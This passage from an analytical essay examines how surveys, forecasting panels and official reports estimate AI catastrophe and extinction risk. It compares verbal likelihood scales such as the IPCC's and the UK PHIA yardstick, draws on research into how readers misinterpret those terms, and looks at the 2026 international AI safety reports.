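| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median for the second version was 10%, twice the median for the first, even though the second describes only one way the first could come about and so should be no more probable. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and a median can easily jump from 5% to 10% because people favour round numbers. But the means also differ by more than chance would usually produce, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Naming a cause seems to make the outcome feel more likely. An author who wants a probability for loss of control would have to decide whether to cite the 10%, knowing that researchers gave a lower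 figure for the broader category that includes it.

Wording had much larger effects on dates. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of nearly 70 years.

Survey answers can also change quickly. Grace and colleagues report that the forecast date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. The median probability of extinction from future AI advances stayed at 5%, but when related forecasts move that fast, a 2023 median is a poor guide to what the field thinks now.

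Critics have mostly objected that only 15% of the people contacted took part in the survey, and that those who worry about extinction may have been keener to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead researcher, replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that most participants were offered payment, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The most persuasive reply is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Campaigners therefore can't account for the result, though people who ignored the invitation could still differ from those who accepted in ways nobody measured.

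Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the questions. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction and how much to people surviving without power over their future, so the figure is hard to compare with the XPT's 3%, which covers only extinction by 2100.

A newer set of answers exists, but in June 2026 AI Impacts still listed the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon".

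### Percentages, odds and examples

A survey that accompanied the XPT produced the fall in the public's estimate from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which titotal cited as a sign of how fragile such numbers are. Several hundred people first gave percentages. Their medians were 2% for AI and 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100, both close to the experts'. The researchers then went back to them with a list of eight or ten rare events and their probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, and the one for any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

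Because the researchers introduced the odds format and the examples together, the experiment can't separate their effects. In a follow-up, they removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. Those people may have meant only that the risk was tiny. Karger recalled a similarly loose use of a percentage. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI extinction and put the risk at "maybe like 15%".

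The lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American's death would be caused by a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which was much closer to the true value of about 1 in 50,000. The example raised her estimate and improved it. But Rodriguez could reason from lightning to stings because both kill a few people every year, and AI extinction has no such comparison.

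Whether experts would react as the public did remains uncertain. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, his institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant a minuscule probability when they wrote 5%, since someone thinking of one in a million who wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. Both points are fair, but a direct test would be better evidence than either.

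### Estimates from 2026

More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe from AI under two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

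| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The scenarios serve part of the purpose that emissions scenarios serve in the IPCC's work on ice sheets. They separate how fast AI will improve from how dangerous it would then be. But they don't specify how much effort companies and governments put into safety, so each forecaster has to guess that. To get one overall figure, a reader also has to decide how likely each scenario is. Quoting the 10% without its condition would make the experts sound more pessimistic than they were.

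The panel also considered much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. In the XPT, superforecasters had been far less worried than the experts about extinction, so a person's views on smaller AI disasters are evidently a poor guide to their views on extinction.

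A separate study at MIT used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's responses in between. Its 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how these risks are related. Suppose each of the 18 has exactly a 10% chance. The chance of at least one is then 10% if they would all happen together or not at all, and about 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if they are independent. The true figure is probably between these, since a single cause, such as a serious flaw in a widely used model, could produce several kinds of harm at once.

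LEAP allows a rough comparison. Its experts thought that an event of the smaller kind, if it occurred, had a one in four chance of coming by 2031. A quarter of 62% implies a chance of about 16% by that year, near the bottom of the range from 10% to 85%. But the two studies use different thresholds for harm, so this could mean that the risks overlap heavily, that the MIT experts had lesser harms in mind, or that the two panels disagree.

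Even a carefully defined question can exclude events that matter to the people who wrote it. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't meet the question's definition because Anthropic had already released the models.

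### What people mean by "doom"

Public figures usually give their estimates with much less definition. Such an estimate is often called a p(doom), meaning the speaker's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several in September, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.
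- Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has given 10–20% for AI causing human extinction, with no date mentioned.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

Amodei's estimate is the highest of these, but he may not be the most pessimistic, because things could go really badly without human extinction. Hubinger's estimate is lower, but it is for a much worse outcome by a set date. It is also far above LEAP's median of 5% by 2050 under rapid progress, which is for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Hubinger's stricter outcome and shorter period should both make the estimate lower than LEAP's, so the definitions can't explain the difference, and Hubinger and the median LEAP expert disagree about the risk itself.

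Some speakers may not mean their number as a probability. Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. People outside the laboratory hear a one in ten chance of dying. The IPCC would express the speaker's uncertainty with a confidence rating instead.

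## What words and numbers each do to an AI risk estimate in a report

An author who has an estimate must still choose whether to report it in words or numbers. Three survey estimates illustrate the effect of this choice. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Assuming rapid AI progress, the LEAP experts gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

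| Estimate | IPCC | ICD 203 (US) | PHIA yardstick (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Exceptionally unlikely | None (the scale starts at 1%) | Remote chance |
| 3% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance | Remote chance |
| 10% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |

On the British yardstick, 0.38% and 3% share the lowest term, although one is about eight times the other. The IPCC's seven standard terms separate those two but group 3% with 10%, unless the author uses the extra term "extremely unlikely" for 3%. An American analyst has no term for 0.38% and would presumably write "almost no chance" anyway.

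A factor of eight matters a great deal when the risk is extinction. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill, so with a world population of 8 billion, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths and a 3% chance means 240 million. An official who reads that there is "a remote chance" of extinction can't tell which probability the author meant, and the two could justify very different spending on prevention.

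The 10% estimate is for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so it implies at least 80 million expected deaths. The 3% estimate implies 240 million, three times that minimum, but it has the milder term on the British and American scales. A likelihood term describes only the probability, so the reader has to keep track of how bad the outcome would be.

### How readers take the terms

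Psychologists have tested whether the public interprets the IPCC's likelihood terms as intended. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability in each. One group was given the IPCC's table of terms, while the other saw the numerical range in every sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

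In the group with only the table, 16% of the estimates for "very unlikely" agreed with the IPCC's definition. Printing the range in the sentence doubled that to 32%. For "very likely" the share rose from 19% to 37%, and the gains for "unlikely" and "likely" were smaller. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. If they do the same with AI, they will take "very unlikely" to mean a much higher risk than the author intended.

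The numbers helped, but about two thirds of the people who had just read "less than 10%" still gave an estimate outside that range. Some may have answered with their own view of the climate.

Budescu recommends printing a range with every term and redrawing the ranges to match ordinary usage. Budescu and other researchers built such a scale from Americans' answers and tested it on answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of those answers matched the new scale, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. But most people use "very unlikely" for a wider range than 0–10%, so redrawing the ranges would make the scale even coarser at the low end, where most estimates of extinction risk lie.

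IPCC authors don't read the terms consistently either. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked them what probability range they would give for "likely" and "very unlikely", each with high or medium confidence. With high confidence, 50% of the ranges for "likely" and 42% of those for "very unlikely" fell inside the IPCC's official ranges. With medium confidence, the shares were 18% and 20%.

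Medium confidence also led the authors to give wider ranges, closer to 50%. They seem to have treated low confidence as a reason to change the probability, contrary to the IPCC's guidance. Giving wider ranges at lower confidence is also the reverse of the scheme proposed by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in which confidence increases as the range widens. So a careful reader of "very unlikely (low confidence)" may raise the probability because of the words in brackets.

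Two phrases for the same probability can also lead readers to focus on different outcomes. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first, participants took both "unlikely" and "a small probability" to mean between 15% and 19%. They then completed a sentence about a flood that ended in "because". After reading "it is unlikely", 91% chose a reason why the flood would not happen, such as the distance from the river, compared with 43% after "there is a small probability".

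"Unlikely" also made people more likely to think that scientists disagreed. In the second experiment, 48% thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist called it "a small possibility". Juanchich and colleagues tested a numerical range of 10–33% on a further group. Much like "a small probability", the range drew attention to the chance that the event would happen and led people to infer more agreement among scientists. The range didn't make people more or less concerned.

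Every official term for a low probability in the table above is negative in this sense, with the possible exception of "remote chance". A sentence that calls losing control of AI "very unlikely" may therefore lead readers to think about why it won't happen, and may also suggest that experts disagree. Experts on AI do disagree, but an author should state this with an agreement rating rather than leave readers to infer it from the prefix in "unlikely".

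### Severe outcomes

People interpret a probability word differently depending on how harmful the event would be. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, cites an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, though the two were equally common. One explanation is that people often soften bad news, and listeners correct for it.

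Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, got the opposite result from 152 science students in Boston. Some played weather forecasters and chose a word for a 10% chance of either a devastating hurricane or early snow flurries. They chose stronger words for the hurricane. Others heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and estimated its probability. Their most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow.

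Patt and Schrag conclude that forecasters exaggerate severe risks and audiences discount the exaggeration. An IPCC author can't exaggerate in this way because the scale fixes which word to use for each probability, so an audience that keeps discounting will underestimate the danger. But the students' answers may instead reflect a belief that hurricanes are rarer than snow. When researchers control for how common the events are, severity usually raises the estimate, although Patt and Schrag mention one study in which the estimate fell again for life-threatening illnesses.

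An AI catastrophe would be extremely severe and has never happened. The severity could raise a reader's estimate, and the lack of precedent could lower it. An author can't predict from these experiments which effect will be stronger, and so has good reason to print the range.

### What rounding costs, and the case for words

The experiments so far concern readers, but Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether forecasters have anything precise to convey. They rounded 888,328 forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 geopolitical questions, to the midpoint of the range for a verbal term. If the extra detail in the numbers was only noise, rounding the forecasts would not make them less accurate.

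The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Rounding to the seven ICD 203 terms made the average score 0.7% worse for all forecasters and 6.1% worse for superforecasters. Rounding to three levels, as when analysts use "high", "medium" and "low" confidence to express likelihood, made it 11.8% worse for all forecasters and 236% worse for superforecasters. Rounding hurt the best forecasters most because their original forecasts contained the most information.

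The 0.7% loss can understate the harm done by the American terms, because the Brier score changes very little with differences between small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 0.38% and an analyst's term rounds it to 3%. The expected penalty is the square of the difference, about 0.0007, which is tiny next to the study's average score of 0.153. The same rounding added 210 million expected deaths in the translation exercise.

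The forecasts in the study also came an average of 76 days before their questions closed. They show that people can make fine distinctions about elections and missile tests a few months ahead, but nobody has shown that anyone can do so for events in 2100.

The strongest argument for words is that numbers can suggest too much precision. Friedman and colleagues quote the US National Intelligence Council, which explained in 2007 that precise figures would "imply more rigor than we intend". The XPT's 0.38%, for example, is the median of wildly different guesses and its last digit is meaningless, yet it looks like a measurement.

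That objection applies to a figure as precise as 0.38%, though, not to numbers in general. "Remote chance" is defined as a chance of up to about 5%, so an author who writes "up to 5%" claims no more precision than one who uses the term. Ulmer and colleagues add that people usually take round numbers as approximations, although readers who are less comfortable with numbers may still misread them.

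Patt and Schrag make a different argument for words, which ranges don't fully answer. Experts who can't agree on a figure may still agree on a term, and if they can't agree on anything, the report may leave the danger out. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts could both have signed a sentence containing "remote chance". But Kent's colleagues also agreed on a phrase while disagreeing about the odds. A defined term sets an upper limit on the probability the signatories can mean, but it can still hide disagreement within its range, so the report should also state the spread of their estimates.

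### A British assessment of AI and cyber attacks

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which uses a calibrated scale, the PHIA yardstick, throughout. Only some of the report's judgements are specific enough to check against later events.

| Judgement | PHIA term | Could events settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks to 2027 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Yes, given definitions of "fully automated" and "advanced" |
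| Universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance (up to 5%) | Yes |
| AI will further cut the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation | Almost certain (95% or more) | Yes for the time, less easily for AI's part in it |
| Criminals will use AI more by 2027 | Highly likely (80–90%) | Yes, given an agreed way to count |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility (40% to below 50%) | No, without a measure of vulnerability |
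| Keeping pace with frontier AI will be critical to cyber resilience for the decade to come | Almost certain | No, since it is hard to imagine what would count against it |
| Insufficient security will give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI | Almost certain | No, since it is close to true by definition |

The vaguest judgements tend to have the strongest likelihood terms. The assessment's opening summary contains seven judgements with a likelihood term, and five are "almost certain". The scale defines "almost certainly" but not words like "critical" or "opportunity", so an agency could build an excellent calibration record from sentences like the last two in the table while telling readers little about the future.

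The judgement about fully automated attacks is the most interesting, because it is specific and could prove right or wrong. AI systems have since become much better at finding software flaws and at working for long periods without help, so an analyst starting afresh in December 2026 might well choose a higher term. Whether the forecast has failed depends partly on whether "to 2027" means the start of that year, which is less than a month away, or the end, which is more than a year away.

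Even a clear case of such an attack would not refute a forecast of about 30%. If another forecaster had given 60%, the attack would favour that forecast by only two to one. If no attack came, that would favour NCSC's forecast by 70 to 40, which is slightly weaker evidence.

The next sentence in the assessment is easier to refute because it has no likelihood term. It states that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", which one fully automated advanced attack would prove wrong. Reading the two sentences together may also lead readers to treat a chance of up to one in three as if it were close to zero.

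### The two international reports

The broadest official assessments of AI risk begin by explaining their scope and how the experts worked, but their introductions include no key to likelihood or confidence terms like the IPCC's. These assessments are the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July from a panel of 40 scientists.

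Bengio and colleagues added forecasts and scenarios to this edition, using work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD. Their executive summary calls it "plausible" that AI progress will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Because the same word covers all three futures, readers can't tell how likely each one is, much as with Kent's "possible". The scenarios are still useful because a government can consider what it would do in each.

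The UN panel's summary warns that the gap between what AI can do and what people can do to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In a United Nations press release (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chairs the other report, said science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in two, but it can correct anyone who thinks scientists have shown AI to be safe.

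Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they act, but AI changes faster than researchers can gather it. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. (Since Bengio leads both groups, the shared diagnosis is not quite two independent findings.)

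The reports' own evidence illustrates the problem because it is already out of date. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel cited a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, half an hour in February would become between 80 minutes and three hours by December. But the leading agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a weaker standard than "reliably", but a reader who relied on the February figure would still badly underestimate today's systems.

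The evidence dilemma makes the IPCC's rules awkward to apply to AI. If authors must wait for high confidence before giving an event a likelihood, they may give it too late to be useful. Coarse terms add further delay, since an estimate of extinction risk could rise tenfold, from 0.4% to 4%, and a British analyst would still write "remote chance". A dated number or range would let readers of the next edition see that the estimate had changed.

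### A shared vocabulary for AI safety

Some AI safety researchers want to adopt the IPCC's terms anyway. Egg Syntax's *AIS terminology proposal* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends that researchers use them whenever they describe a probability in words in position papers and other public writing. Egg Syntax thinks that most people who dispute AI risk are honestly confused about what researchers are claiming, and that consistent terms would help. The IPCC's terms are an obvious choice because climate scientists have used them for decades in an equally controversial field.

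However, Budescu's results show that long use does not guarantee success. A commenter on the post suggested putting the number in brackets after the word every time, which that research supports better. Egg Syntax agreed that this would often be an improvement and that in most cases it is best to just give the numbers.

Egg Syntax also raises the objection described in the post as the strongest, that AI researchers sometimes need to express probabilities too extreme for the scale to distinguish. The suggested answer is to use numbers in those cases. But many estimates of extinction from AI are that extreme, so the vocabulary would be least useful for the risk that most worries its intended users. Another commenter pointed to the PHIA yardstick, but noted that it is even coarser at the extremes.

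More fundamentally, the proposal takes the IPCC's words without the rules about when authors may use them. A researcher could call a catastrophe "very unlikely" based on a guess, and readers who know the term from climate reports might assume that a team of authors had weighed the evidence and had high confidence in it.

Even with a shared likelihood scale, AI developers could mean different things when they rate the risk from their own models as "low" or "very low". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a developer may call a risk low because the harm is improbable, because it would be small, or because safeguards would probably stop it. A 0.38% chance of harm is a low risk if the harm is a day's lost service, but not if it is extinction. Unless developers publish the probability and the harm behind each rating, readers cannot check whether two models rated "low" are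 equally safe.
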